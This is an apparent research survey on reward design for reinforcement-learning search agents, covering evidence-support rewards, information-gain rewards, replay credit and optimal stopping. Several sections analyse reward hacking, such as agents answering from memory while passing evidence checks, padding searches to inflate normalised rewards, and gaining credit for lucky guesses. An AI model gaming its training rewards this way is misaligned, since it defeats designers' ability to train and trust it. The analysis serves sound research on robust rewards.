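A language model judges how well the cited evidence supports the answer and, separately, whether the answer is right. Support counts for more at first, while the agent is seldom right, and the weight moves to correctness as the agent improves. Here $\bar{c}$ is the running average of correctness in recent training, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the weight shifts. The total reward is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the attempt's format is invalid.

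Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and D cites whatever it retrieves, so its verdict doesn't change after the swap. B made no tool call, so it earns nothing for citations, the swap or support.

| Attempt | Citation check | Swap test | Answer | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 | +1.48 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 | −1.18 |
| C | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.57 | +0.27 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.58 |

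Training now discourages B's lucky guess and slightly reinforces C's good searches. But D scores higher than B. Even if $\alpha$ fell to 0, B would only tie with D, because well-formed citations alone score as much as a right answer alone. An agent that already knew the answer and didn't search would score the same as B.

### Results with the same tools

Ma, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on attempts generated with GPT-5, then trained it with these rewards. They compared it with DeepResearcher+, which is DeepResearcher trained with the same tools. Across seven question sets, Proof-of-Use averaged an F1 of 57.2 and DeepResearcher+ averaged 52.6. When a language model scored the answers, the averages were 67.4 and 60.2. This gap may be larger partly because Proof-of-Use also rewards answers that a language model judges correct during training. The original DeepResearcher,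 which has only web tools, averaged an F1 of 53.9, so adding tools slightly lowered the F1 of an agent trained only on format and answers.

The fine-tuned model averaged only 35.5 before reinforcement learning, so imitating GPT-5 doesn't explain the result by itself. It may still have helped, since Jin, Paladugu and Xiong found that fine-tuning on careful searches made later reinforcement learning much more effective. DeepResearcher+ seems to have started without such fine-tuning, so the rewards may account for only part of the gain over DeepResearcher+.

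The ablations, which changed one part at a time, suggest that the support score matters a great deal. Without it, training became unstable and often collapsed in its later stages. A fixed mix of support and correctness slowed early learning and lowered final performance. Using two swaps per attempt made training steadier and improved final performance. These runs measured performance, so they don't show how much the agent's answers depended on the evidence.

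In another test, the agents answered biomedical questions with a search tool they hadn't seen in training. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered the score on the BioASQ question set from 45.6 to 43.9 for Proof-of-Use and from 38.9 to 31.8 for the original DeepResearcher. On a second set, the scores fell from 48.7 to 48.3 and from 42.1 to 37.6, respectively. This is good evidence that the Proof-of-Use agent is harder to distract, although it had also trained with more tools than the original DeepResearcher.

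The most direct check for the second sign replaced the retrieved text with the single word "content". DeepResearcher continued after writing that it had found the information, while the Proof-of-Use agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. The researchers say this contrast was consistent across questions but give one example. The check is also very similar to the swap used to train the Proof-of-Use agent, and an empty result is much easier to notice than a changed date.

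### When the verdict responds but the answer does not

The swap test measures the probability of one word, not what the agent writes next, so an agent could learn to recognise whether results are on topic and still answer from memory. The agent that settled on the Corran Bridge before searching could score 0.90, the same as A. The support score wouldn't detect this, because the cited pages do support its answer. If D's verdicts also responded to the topic of the text, D's total would rise to 0.57, level with C's.

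Training the verdict to respond to evidence could plausibly influence the reasoning too, because the model writes the verdict first and its later words depend on its earlier ones. The swap test doesn't measure this effect. The reward is also larger for extreme verdicts. A drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.01 gets a reward of 0.98, while a drop from 0.7 to 0.2 gets 0.5, even if the retrieved page is ambiguous and 0.7 is more sensible than 0.99.

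Another problem is that training on the made-up passages can't teach the agent to check or doubt the claims in them. Suppose the agent finds a page about bridge paint unhelpful, and the program replaces it with an invented statement that the Corran Bridge opened in 1938. The agent earns more if its probability of "yes" rises, whether or not the statement is true. A "yes" could be reasonable, since the verdict is about helpfulness and a careful researcher would want to follow up such a claim. But the program uses the passage only to recompute the verdict, and the agent never continues from it.

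### Testing the next step or the answer

A reward can instead test what the agent does after the verdict. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, score the agent's next reasoning and query. Their method, CIPO, computes how likely that text was with the retrieved passages visible and with them hidden from the model:

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\Big[\log \pi(a \mid h, E) - \log \pi(a \mid h, \text{hidden } E)\Big]$$

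Here $a$ is the next step, $m$ is its length in tokens, $h$ is everything before the retrieved passages, and $E$ is the passages. If A writes "the Alder Bridge opened in 1931, so I need the Corran date", that sentence is much less likely without the Alder page, so the score is high. D's next query is almost the same as its last one, so hiding the results probably has little effect on its likelihood. The extra calculation increased training time by 5% to 9%.

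*Search-G1* tests the answer itself. It deletes the retrieved text just before the answer, keeps the agent's earlier reasoning, and checks whether the model now answers differently. Doing this for every attempt would be expensive, so the method trains a small predictor to estimate the result from the model's internal activity, and retrains it every 25 updates. A right answer earns extra credit in proportion to

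$$d\,(1-b)$$

where $d$ is the estimated dependence on the evidence and $b$ is the estimated chance that the model could answer without searching. Wrong answers earn no credit for dependence.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, *Search-G1* answered 51.2% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, compared with 41.7% for Search-R1 in the same setup. When the researchers replaced the fact that gave the answer, the *Search-G1* agent kept its old answer in 2.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Search-R1. But human raters found almost no advantage over using GPT-5 to judge the evidence. On 600 shared questions, they rated 36.0% of answers from *Search-G1* as both correct and supported, compared with 35.5% of answers from the agent trained with the GPT-5 judge.

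Deleting evidence is a weak test when a question has few possible answers. If the model's best guess without the pages is also "Corran", A's answer doesn't change and its research looks unused. Gao and Marttinen's method might underrate facts that several sources confirm. *Search-G1* avoids that problem because it deletes all the retrieved text at once.

### Dependence is not good judgment

An agent can depend entirely on a page that it should have rejected. The CIPO experiments measured this by having a language model judge which evidence the agent relied on. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

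| Reward | Attempts that relied on supporting evidence | Attempts that relied on irrelevant evidence | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 37.2 |
| Dependence only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 43.0 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 50.4 |

Rewarding dependence alone more than doubled reliance on both supporting and irrelevant evidence. Adding the answer reward corrected the reliance on irrelevant evidence. The F1 gain from rewarding dependence alone is uncertain, because it reached 43.0 here, while Guo and colleagues report 42.9 for ordinary GRPO with the same model in a separate comparison.

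The answer reward can correct the agent only when bad evidence leads to wrong answers during training. If nearly all the training pages are accurate, believing them nearly always leads to a correct answer, and the agent has little incentive to learn when to doubt a page.

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in *CTRL-RAG*, a method for answering from supplied documents. *CTRL-RAG* rewards an answer according to how much less likely it becomes when the most important supporting document is removed. This can favour what they call "faithfully wrong" answers, which accurately follow a mistaken document. Multiplying the reward by correctness removes the credit for those answers, but it doesn't help an agent that rightly disagrees with a document. If the model correctly remembers that the Corran Bridge opened in 1928 and the document gives 1938, the document makes the right answer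 less likely, so that answer earns little or nothing for depending on the document. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work.

False evidence already misleads agents easily. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), adding one misleading document raised the average share of research reports that endorsed a false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. *EchoSpec* found that search agents trained by reinforcement learning follow repeated but unsupported claims. An agent misled this way would pass a test of dependence, because its conclusion did change with the evidence.

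### Replaying a decision

A program can change the agent's action instead of the evidence. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this with PCCC-RL (called CVT-RL in an earlier version). The program saves the state of the tools before each decision. To test a decision, it restores that state twice, takes the agent's own action once and an alternative once, and lets the same fixed policy finish both attempts. An attempt scores 1 only if the answer is right and the agent lists exactly the known supporting evidence. The difference between the two scores, $D$, is a noisy measure of the action's worth.

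This is useful when a failed attempt contains a good search. Suppose C's third search finds the Corran page, and the alternative is to answer immediately. After the search, the policy might read both dates correctly in four replays out of five. Without it, the policy can't list the Corran page and always scores 0. The search is therefore worth about 0.8 on average, even though C misread the date.

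Replaying every decision would take too much computation. A predictor gives each action a provisional credit $d$, and the program replays a decision only with some probability $q$. The final credit is

$$\hat{\Delta} = d + \frac{S}{q}(D - d)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the program replayed the decision and 0 if it didn't. Suppose $d$ is 0.2, $q$ is 0.25 and a replay would give $D = 1$. A quarter of the time the credit is 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4, and otherwise it is 0.2, so the average is exactly 1. The correction removes the predictor's error on average, but at the cost of occasional very large credits.

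The program must also choose the alternative independently of the agent's action. If it always picked an equally good alternative, every difference would be 0 and the agent would learn nothing.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several pages, 56.7% of PCCC-RL's responses had both the right answer and the complete evidence, compared with 49.3% for GRPO and 52.5% for a baseline that had the same access to replays but lacked the statistical correction. On MuSiQue, the corresponding figures were 36.8%, 29.5% and 33.0%. C3, another method that compares alternative continuations, came within a point of PCCC-RL on both sets and was slightly ahead on a third. When Meng and colleagues compared PCCC-RL with the uncorrected method on a single training update, using identical replay records, its advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. If the benefit does come from the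 correction, it takes many updates to appear.

Replay has two limits as a test of evidence use. The program must restore the tools exactly, which is difficult on the live web. Also, because the score requires a complete list of evidence, a search can earn credit just by letting the agent cite a page. An agent that already knew about the Corran Bridge would still need that search to score 1. In separate tests that changed or removed facts, PCCC-RL agents responded correctly more often than the baseline with replays (69.4% vs. 63.8%), so the training seems to have improved more than just the citations.

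### Using more evidence of poor quality

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Seek Evidence*, studied an agent that reads chest X-rays. The agent starts with a probability that a finding, such as a collapsed lung, is present. It can request an evidence score from an outside tool, then commit to a conclusion, abstain or stop. The reward is the negative of the Brier score, the squared difference between the final probability $p$ and the truth $g$, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it isn't:

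$$R = -(p-g)^2$$

On 200 examples, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.491 without evidence, 0.442 when the untrained agent could request it, and 0.403 after reinforcement learning. The trained agent's score was 18% better than the score without evidence, but still worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%, which requires no information.

The researchers then tested whether the evidence affected the decision. In 77 cases where the agent had adopted evidence, they hid the image region it had used, and the Brier score rose from 0.441 to 0.470. They take this as proof that the agent's decisions depend on its evidence. But the test is hard to interpret because they describe the evidence source in this version as non-visual, so hiding part of the image might instead have affected the model's own reading of the X-ray. They also don't report comparing this with hiding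 a random region of the same size.

Some dependence was inevitable in any case, because a fixed formula combines the agent's belief with the evidence:

$$p_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,p + w\,p_{\text{evidence}}$$

The agent chooses whether to request evidence, but the weight $w$ stays the same however reliable the evidence is. To save time during training, the agent's own model replaced the outside tool, so the agent couldn't learn from experience how much to trust the tool.

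The quality of the evidence made a large difference. The 0.403 result used calibrated scores, so findings given a 70% probability should be present about 70% of the time. With uncalibrated scores from the image tool, reinforcement learning increased the share of cases in which the agent adopted evidence from 23.5% to 35.0%. But the agent's Brier score worsened from 0.483 to 0.499, slightly worse than with no evidence. Huang and colleagues also tried accepting evidence only if it differed enough from the agent's current belief. Loosening this rule raised adoption from zero to 4.5% of cases, and the Brier score stayed at about 0.48.

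## Can a reward measure how much a search has taught the agent?

A designer who knows the right answer can measure how much each search raises the probability the model gives that answer, and reward the agent for the increase. Researchers call this an information-gain reward. If training used the plain sum of the gains, an agent couldn't earn more by adding useless searches. But most versions used in training change that sum, and all of them depend on how well the model interprets its evidence.

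### Measuring the change in belief

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained agents to play 20 Questions. The agent has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, and another language model replies. After each reply, the training program puts the true word into a fixed sentence and reads off the probability that the agent's own model gives it. This is the agent's belief, $b_t$. The gain from turn *t* is the change in the logarithm of this belief:

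$$\Delta\text{Belief}_t = \log\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the gain is in bits, so doubling the belief earns 1 bit and halving it loses 1 bit. The calculation needs no judge or separately trained reward model.

To check whether gains in an agent's belief in the correct word track its progress, Auzina and colleagues had agents draft eight questions at every turn and use the one whose reply raised that belief most. Success rose for every model they tried, which suggests that the gains do track progress, although a real player couldn't choose questions this way without already knowing the word. The team then used the gains as rewards in training, a method they call ΔBelief-RL. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way found 24.8% of unseen words, compared with 16.5% after ordinary GRPO.

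Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, applied a similar idea to web search. Their method, IGPO, rewards the change in the probability itself, $b_t - b_{t-1}$, rather than in its logarithm. It computes this probability as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that long answers don't automatically look improbable. The reward for the final turn is the answer's F1 score.

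The choice between probability and logarithm matters most on hard questions. A search that raises the belief from 0.01 to 0.02 earns 0.01 under IGPO but one bit under the logarithmic version. That is as much as the logarithmic version gives a search that raises the belief from 0.5 to 1. But logarithmic gains have no upper or lower limit. In the 20 Questions experiments they ranged from about −22 to 24, while an IGPO gain always lies between −1 and 1.

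With a 7-billion-parameter model, IGPO averaged an F1 of 58.7 on seven question sets, against 51.9 for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 47.6 and 32.3. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller model's larger improvement to its many groups in which every attempt gets the same answer reward. The belief still changes in those groups, so the model can still learn from them. Later comparisons have been less favorable to IGPO, and *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* found it about level with Search-R1.

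### Why useless searches do not raise the total

Suppose the bridge question had four candidates instead of two, so that the agent starts with a belief of 0.25 in the right one. Adding up the gains over *T* turns cancels every intermediate belief:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\log b_t - \log b_{t-1}\big) = \log b_T - \log b_0$$

This cancellation is called telescoping. Only the first and last beliefs matter, so an agent that goes from 0.25 to 1 earns 2 bits by any route:

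| Belief in the right answer | Gains in bits | Plain total | Total if only increases count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 1, −1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |

The third agent runs two useless searches and gets no reward for them. It doesn't lose any either, so a designer who cares about speed has to penalize turns separately. The fourth agent lowers its belief and then restores it. Under the plain total, the loss cancels the recovery, but if the reward ignores losses, the agent gets one extra bit for learning the same thing twice.

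ΔBelief-RL's reward for a turn includes $\lambda\max(\Delta\text{Belief}_t, 0)$, where λ is 0.1, so it ignores decreases in belief. Auzina and colleagues also tried $\Delta\text{Belief}_t$ without the cutoff at zero. That version has the theoretical guarantee, but they found that large negative values could outweigh the reward for winning and destabilise training. Training worked best when the reward counted only increases.

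Other parts of the method limit the damage. Every turn carries a penalty of 0.05, and a repeated question carries a penalty of 1. A detour that halves the belief and then restores it takes two turns, so it incurs a penalty of 0.10 and earns about 0.07 (using natural logarithms). It increases the total reward only if the belief falls by a factor of more than about 2.7 and then recovers. ΔBelief-RL also compares each turn's reward only with rewards at the same turn of other attempts and doesn't add in later gains, so the recovery doesn't directly reinforce the turn that lowered the belief. In the experiments, repeated questions declined faster than under ordinary GRPO. That is reassuring, but the players who answered the questions were mostly truthful, whereas a web agent can find misleading pages at any time and then correct itself.

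### Rewards that prefer evidence in stages

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that a reward can favour the wrong evidence even when beliefs never move backwards. In their example, four hidden bits define sixteen equally likely worlds. One action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one per turn, and the agent can then never learn the fourth. They compare four rewards for changes in an exact posterior, which a program can calculate in a small artificial task like this:

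| Reward for a change in the posterior | All four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (squared changes) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger (squared changes in square roots) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute changes | 1.88 | 3 |

Under the absolute reward, learning one bit earns 1, because it rules out half of the remaining worlds, which lose a total probability of 0.5, and the other half gain 0.5. Learning everything at once earns 15/8, or about 1.88, because the true world rises from 1/16 to 1 and the rest fall by 15/16 in total. A single update always earns less than 2, so three one-bit updates, which earn 3 in total, beat a complete answer. An agent that maximised this reward, or the Hellinger reward, would always leave the fourth bit unknown.

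Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this because their expected totals telescope. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds, each with nonzero initial probability, both totals are strictly higher for any policy that acquires strictly better evidence. The proof assumes exact Bayesian updating, which language models only approximate.

With infinitely many possible worlds, even information gain can score good and bad evidence equally. Another of their examples is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent can inspect the machine at the start to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, or it can skip the inspection and wait to hear it. Over unlimited time, the agent earns 2 bits either way. But if it skips the inspection, it can't be certain whether the alarm will ring for as long as the machine stays silent. If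 later rewards are discounted at all, inspecting earns more.

### What reward shaping guarantees

The telescoping argument is close to an older result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing the best policy. They proved that it is always safe to add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

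for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here Φ, the potential, is a fixed function of the state alone, and γ is the same discount that the task applies to later rewards. The potential must also be zero once an attempt has ended. The extra rewards then cancel along the way and leave only $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which is the same for every attempt at a question. If the extra reward has any other form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy.

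Undiscounted information gain has this form during the search, with $\Phi = \log b$. It fails the condition on the end of the attempt, because the reward doesn't subtract $\log b_T$ when the agent answers. So information gain changes what the agent is trained to do. It favours attempts that end with a stronger belief in the right answer, which is probably what the designer wants. If A's belief in "Corran" rises from 0.5 to 0.95, A earns 0.93 bits, while B, which never searches, earns 0.

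A designer could restore the guarantee by subtracting $\log b_T$ at the end. But every attempt at the question would then have the same total bonus, and GRPO's comparison with the group average would cancel it. The bonus could then help only a method that gives separate credit to each turn.

Two other conditions are easy to break. First, the potential must stay fixed, but it comes from the model being trained, so it is fixed only within one round of scoring. Second, discounted gains cancel only if γ is inside the formula, as above. If the plain gains are discounted instead, at 0.9 per turn, an agent whose belief rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and falls back earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 bits, and it could repeat this. IGPO avoids this second problem in its experiments by setting γ to 1.

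### What normalisation does to the total

GRPO's normalisation is harmless if the program adds up each attempt's rewards before comparing the totals, because attempts with equal totals still get equal advantages. IGPO instead pools the rewards from every turn of every attempt in the group, including the answer rewards, and normalises each one before adding them up. A turn's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from that turn onward, so each extra turn subtracts the group's mean reward once more.

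Here are the four attempts at the original two-bridge question. Suppose that in C the model reads the Corran page correctly at first and misreads the date only when it writes its final reasoning.

| Attempt | Belief in "Corran" at the start and after each search | Gains plus answer reward | Advantage if totals are normalised | IGPO advantage of first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.95 | 1.45 | +1.32 | +1.93 |
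| B | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.50 | +2.30 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.50 | −0.92 |
| D | 0.5 throughout | 0 | −1.32 | −3.31 |

The totals rank the attempts as a user would, except that B's lucky guess still ranks above C's research. IGPO clearly separates C from D, but it also ranks B's guess above A's first search. The mean reward in this group is positive, so each search lowers A's total, while B makes no searches.

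If the mean is negative, extra turns add to the advantage instead. Suppose two attempts both find a misleading page that lowers the belief from 0.5 to 0.2, and both answer wrongly. One stops there, while the other runs four more useless searches first. Both have a raw total of −0.3, but after IGPO's normalisation, the first turn has an advantage of −1.15 in the short attempt and +1.15 in the long one. This effect may be one reason why IGPO searched more often than Search-R1 in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*.

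Wang and colleagues argue that their reward isn't subject to hacking, because training on the gains without any answer reward still gave an average F1 of 52.8, slightly above GRPO. That result shows that accuracy didn't collapse, but not whether the agents padded their searches.

Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A²TGPO*, keep IGPO's gains but change how training uses them. They identify three problems:

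- The first search usually brings the largest gain, simply because the agent knew least before it. IGPO's pooled comparison treats this as a sign of skill. A²TGPO compares first searches only with first searches, second with second, and so on.
- Sums over many turns tend to be larger than sums over few. A²TGPO divides each sum by the square root of the number of terms.
- IGPO limits every update to the same size. A²TGPO allows larger updates on turns with high gains and smaller ones on turns with low gains.

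A²TGPO also normalises the answer reward separately. In the example with the misleading page, both attempts would get an advantage of 0, because their first searches had equal gains and the method doesn't count the gain at any turn that only one attempt reached. A²TGPO doesn't restore the telescoping sum in general, though, because it still subtracts a separate average at each turn.

In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model on questions that link several facts, IGPO scored 44.9% exact match, below GRPO's 46.0%. The score rose to 46.3% with turns compared by position, 46.7% with the sums rescaled, and 48.1% with varied update limits. With two larger models, IGPO beat GRPO by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. How a method normalises the gains seems to matter about as much as whether it uses them.

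The gains can also guide sampling. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) builds attempts as a branching tree and uses the gains to decide which unfinished branches to extend.

### The belief belongs to the model

All these methods measure how the model interprets the evidence, which can differ from what the evidence shows. Suppose the model in C immediately misreads the Corran page, and its belief in "Corran" falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The search that found the deciding page then earns −0.3 under IGPO, or −1.32 bits, while each of D's useless searches earns 0. Training would discourage the best search in the attempt because of a reading error, even though a model that read the page correctly would have earned a large reward for the same search.

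*CIGPO* (2026), which trains agents to read evidence over several turns, compares gains with results in 3,972 attempts. The total gain averaged 4.06 in attempts with mostly correct answers, 2.10 in those with completely wrong answers in a valid format, and 2.97 in those that broke the format rules. Gains tend to be higher when the agent succeeds, but an agent can gain a good deal and still fail. The paper warns that the difference may also partly reflect easier questions.

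The 20 Questions results raise a similar doubt. In the 4-billion-parameter model, ΔBelief-RL produced larger and more sustained increases in belief than ordinary GRPO. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, beliefs rose about as they had before reinforcement learning, although the success rate more than doubled. The smaller model may therefore have improved less by finding more informative questions than by some other change, such as repeating fewer questions.

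### Less uncertainty can mean a confident error

A reward could instead measure how certain the agent is, whatever it is certain about. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, start from this idea in a method called InfoReasoner. The model writes 12 answers without the retrieved evidence and 12 with it. An entailment model groups answers that imply each other, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as one. The program adds up the probabilities in each group and calculates the entropy, a measure of how widely the belief is spread over the groups:

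$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c)$$

The gain is the fall in entropy. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but it can reward mistakes. If A's searches leave the model 95% sure of "Corran" and C's misreading leaves it 95% sure of "Alder", the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.29 in both cases, so both earn 0.71 bits.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and train with a different reward, the change in the log probability of the *correct* group. Under this reward, A earns 0.93 bits and C loses 3.32. It handles differences in wording better than IGPO, which measures the probability of one exact string, but it again requires the designer to know the right answer.

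InfoReasoner also measures each search's gain against having no evidence, not against the previous turn, and averages the gains, so they don't telescope. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.25 without evidence, 0.5 with the results of the first search, and 1 with those of the second. The gains are 1 and 2 bits, an average of 1.5. Repeating the second search raises the average to 1.67, so the agent can increase its reward without learning anything new.

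With a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven question sets was 29.9% without the gain reward and 34.6% with it at the best weight, 0.6. The results at other weights were irregular (32.7% at 0.2, 30.4% at 0.8 and 32.0% at 1.0), which suggests that chance accounts for part of the 4.7-point improvement. Still, every weight tested above zero gave higher accuracy than leaving the gain reward out.

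### Rewards without a known answer

These rewards need a known answer, which limits where they can work. Wang and colleagues note that IGPO doesn't suit open-ended tasks. Auzina and colleagues warn that when several answers are acceptable, measuring the agent's belief in only one of them may make its answers less varied. If the accepted answer is wrong or out of date, the reward penalises the agent for finding a page that corrects it.

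*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring how much a user's reply changes what the agent does next. It trains agents to help users whose requests leave out necessary details, such as the dates of a flight. To compute the reward, the program replaces the user's reply with "No information found" and measures how much less likely the agent's next action becomes. CIPO scores search results in nearly the same way. The agent gets credit for a good question even if it later fails at the task.

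The weight on this reward is highest when all the attempts in a group have the same outcome and shrinks towards zero as the outcomes differ more, so the reward matters most when the answer reward provides no training signal. Kong and colleagues report results 14% to 16% better than those of GRPO-based methods across tasks that include clarifying requests, writing code with a user and using tools.

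Broad questions might inflate this reward. If the agent asks a traveller to describe everything about the trip, the long reply will probably affect the next action in many ways, whether or not the agent needed most of it. Kong and colleagues found that high scores were concentrated on steps relevant to the task. This is good evidence that the reward doesn't simply favour arbitrary changes in behaviour, but weaker evidence that it doesn't favour broad questions, since these are usually relevant even if they ask for far more than the agent needs.

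They also prove that an agent needs a minimum total gain to succeed reliably. To identify one of 16 equally likely requests every time, for example, it must gain at least 4 bits. The proof compares the agent's action with its average behaviour over all possible replies, but the training reward uses one particular message instead of that average, so the result applies to it only approximately. A high total gain also doesn't mean that the agent has understood the request, because a false reply can change its next action as much as a true one.

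## Can an agent learn when it has enough evidence to answer?

Rewarding an agent for what each search adds doesn't teach it when to stop searching. Agents can learn this in simulated tasks, where a program can calculate exactly what the evidence shows. In the clearest experiment, training changed when the agents answered, but not how well they chose their steps or read their evidence. No program can do this calculation for the open web, so methods there rely on estimates or on a penalty for each search, and both can reward guessing.

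### Answering as a stopping problem

At every turn, the agent can answer now or pay for another search. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. Let $b$ be the posterior, the probabilities that the evidence so far gives to each possible answer, and let $c$ be the cost of a search. The value of the agent's position is

$$V(b) = \max\Big(\max_y b(y),\ \ \mathbb{E}[V(b')] - c\Big)$$

The first term is the agent's chance of being right if it gives the most likely answer now. The second is what it can expect after one more search, which changes the posterior to $b'$. The agent should stop searching when the first term is at least as large as the second.

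Suppose the agent has found the Alder page, so its chance of being right is still 0.5, and the Corran page would raise it to 0.95. There is an even chance that the search engine can find the Corran page, and if it can, each good query finds it half the time. The next query therefore has a 0.25 chance of success and raises the agent's expected chance of being right by 0.25 × 0.45, or about 0.11. After one failure, it is more likely that the search engine can't find the page, so another query would add only 0.075, and after two failures 0.045. If each search carries a penalty of 0.05, the agent should stop searching after two failures. A user would then want to know that the evidence is missing.

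According to *DoGBench* (2026), *SeekBench* found that in 76.5% of attempts, search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence.

### The cups example

Sin and colleagues criticise answer rewards because they also reward lucky guesses. They propose Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB), which bases the reward on the evidence an agent gathers rather than on whether its answer is correct.

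In one of their tasks, the agent must find a red cylinder under one of four cups. It has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so the cylinder is under cup 2 or cup 4 with equal probability. Here is how two possible next actions score:

| Next action | RLVB reward | Answer reward if the cylinder is under cup 4 | Answer reward if it is under cup 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift cup 2 | 0.00 | None yet | None yet |
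| Answer "cup 4" | −7.42 | 1 | 0 |

The guess gets −7.42 whether it is right or wrong. (A variant that also scores the agent's written belief gives −0.07 for the lift and −7.49 for the guess, but the main version scores only the action.)

The calculation has three steps:

1. The program that runs the game lists every place the cylinder could be and removes those that contradict what the agent has seen. This gives the exact posterior.
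2. A teacher, which is a fixed procedure and not another language model, looks ahead from that posterior. It values an answer by the logarithm of its chance of being right, with a small discount for time. It values a lift by averaging over what the lift might reveal and assuming the best action afterwards.
3. The teacher converts these values into a probability for each action. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the action it took.

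In symbols, leaving out an adjustment for how reliable the agent's past answers were,

$$Q(\text{answer } y) = \log\big(d_t\, b(y)\big), \qquad Q(\text{lift } a) = \sum_o p(o \mid b,a)\,V(b^{a,o})$$

Here $d_t$ is the time discount, $o$ is what the lift might reveal, $b^{a,o}$ is the posterior after seeing it, and $V$ is the value of the best next action. A temperature τ controls how strongly the teacher favors the better action.

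With τ = 0.1, this reproduces the guess's score. Answering now halves the chance of being right, which lowers the score by log 2 / 0.1, or about 6.9. Saving a turn adds 0.2. The teacher also splits its probability between the two equally good guesses, which subtracts another 0.7, for a total of about −7.4.

The program can compute the reward from the rules of the game, so no judge is needed. Giving a judge the hidden answer can make its scoring worse. A judge that checks answers against the cylinder's true location gives the agent half marks for writing that it is under cup 2 or cup 4, but full marks for writing "cup 4" without evidence and happening to be right.

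A teacher program with advance access to every search result could score the bridge attempts in the same way. B's guess would score about −7 even though it was right. A's first search leaves the odds at even, so an information-gain reward gives it nothing, but the teacher would score it well because its scoring accounts for what the second page will add. C's useful searches would score as well as A's, and only its wrong answer would receive a large penalty.

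An answer reward can favour waiting for more evidence. With two cups left, guessing earns 0.5 on average, while lifting one more cup and then answering earns nearly 1. Sin and colleagues' claim that an answer reward can't teach an agent when to commit is therefore too strong in general. But the reward signal is noisy, and in their experiments between 19% and 53% of GRPO's groups still contained no successful attempt after 50 updates. RLVB instead samples several possible turns from the same point in an attempt and compares their scores without dividing by the standard deviation.

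### More evidence, but no better reading of it

Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on HiddenGames, a set of seven tasks that includes the cups and Minesweeper. They tested the models on new games from this set and on two benchmarks absent from training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a large picture and has up to 35 moves to work out what it shows. In RoboQuest, it searches and tests objects in simulated kitchens. These are the average accuracies of the three models:

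| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 17.4% | 34.7% |
| Answer reward (GRPO) | 26.8% | 15.1% | 32.0% |
| Answer reward and a judge's score for beliefs (PPO) | 30.9% | 20.4% | 49.1% |
| RLVB | 38.6% | 30.2% | 59.3% |

Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, RLVB scored 17.1 points above the untrained models, 18.1 above GRPO and 9.3 above the judge-based method. It beat the judge-based method in eight of the nine. On one model, RLVB took 74 GPU-hours, while the judge-based method took 120 GPU-hours and about 12,600 calls to the judge.

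Part of the gain over the untrained models comes from the output format, in which RLVB agents list the answers they still consider possible before each action. Adding this list to the untrained models' output raised their accuracy by 3.8 points on average, but most of the improvement remains after accounting for this. The judge-based comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the judge scored only the agent's beliefs, while the answer reward trained the decision to stop.

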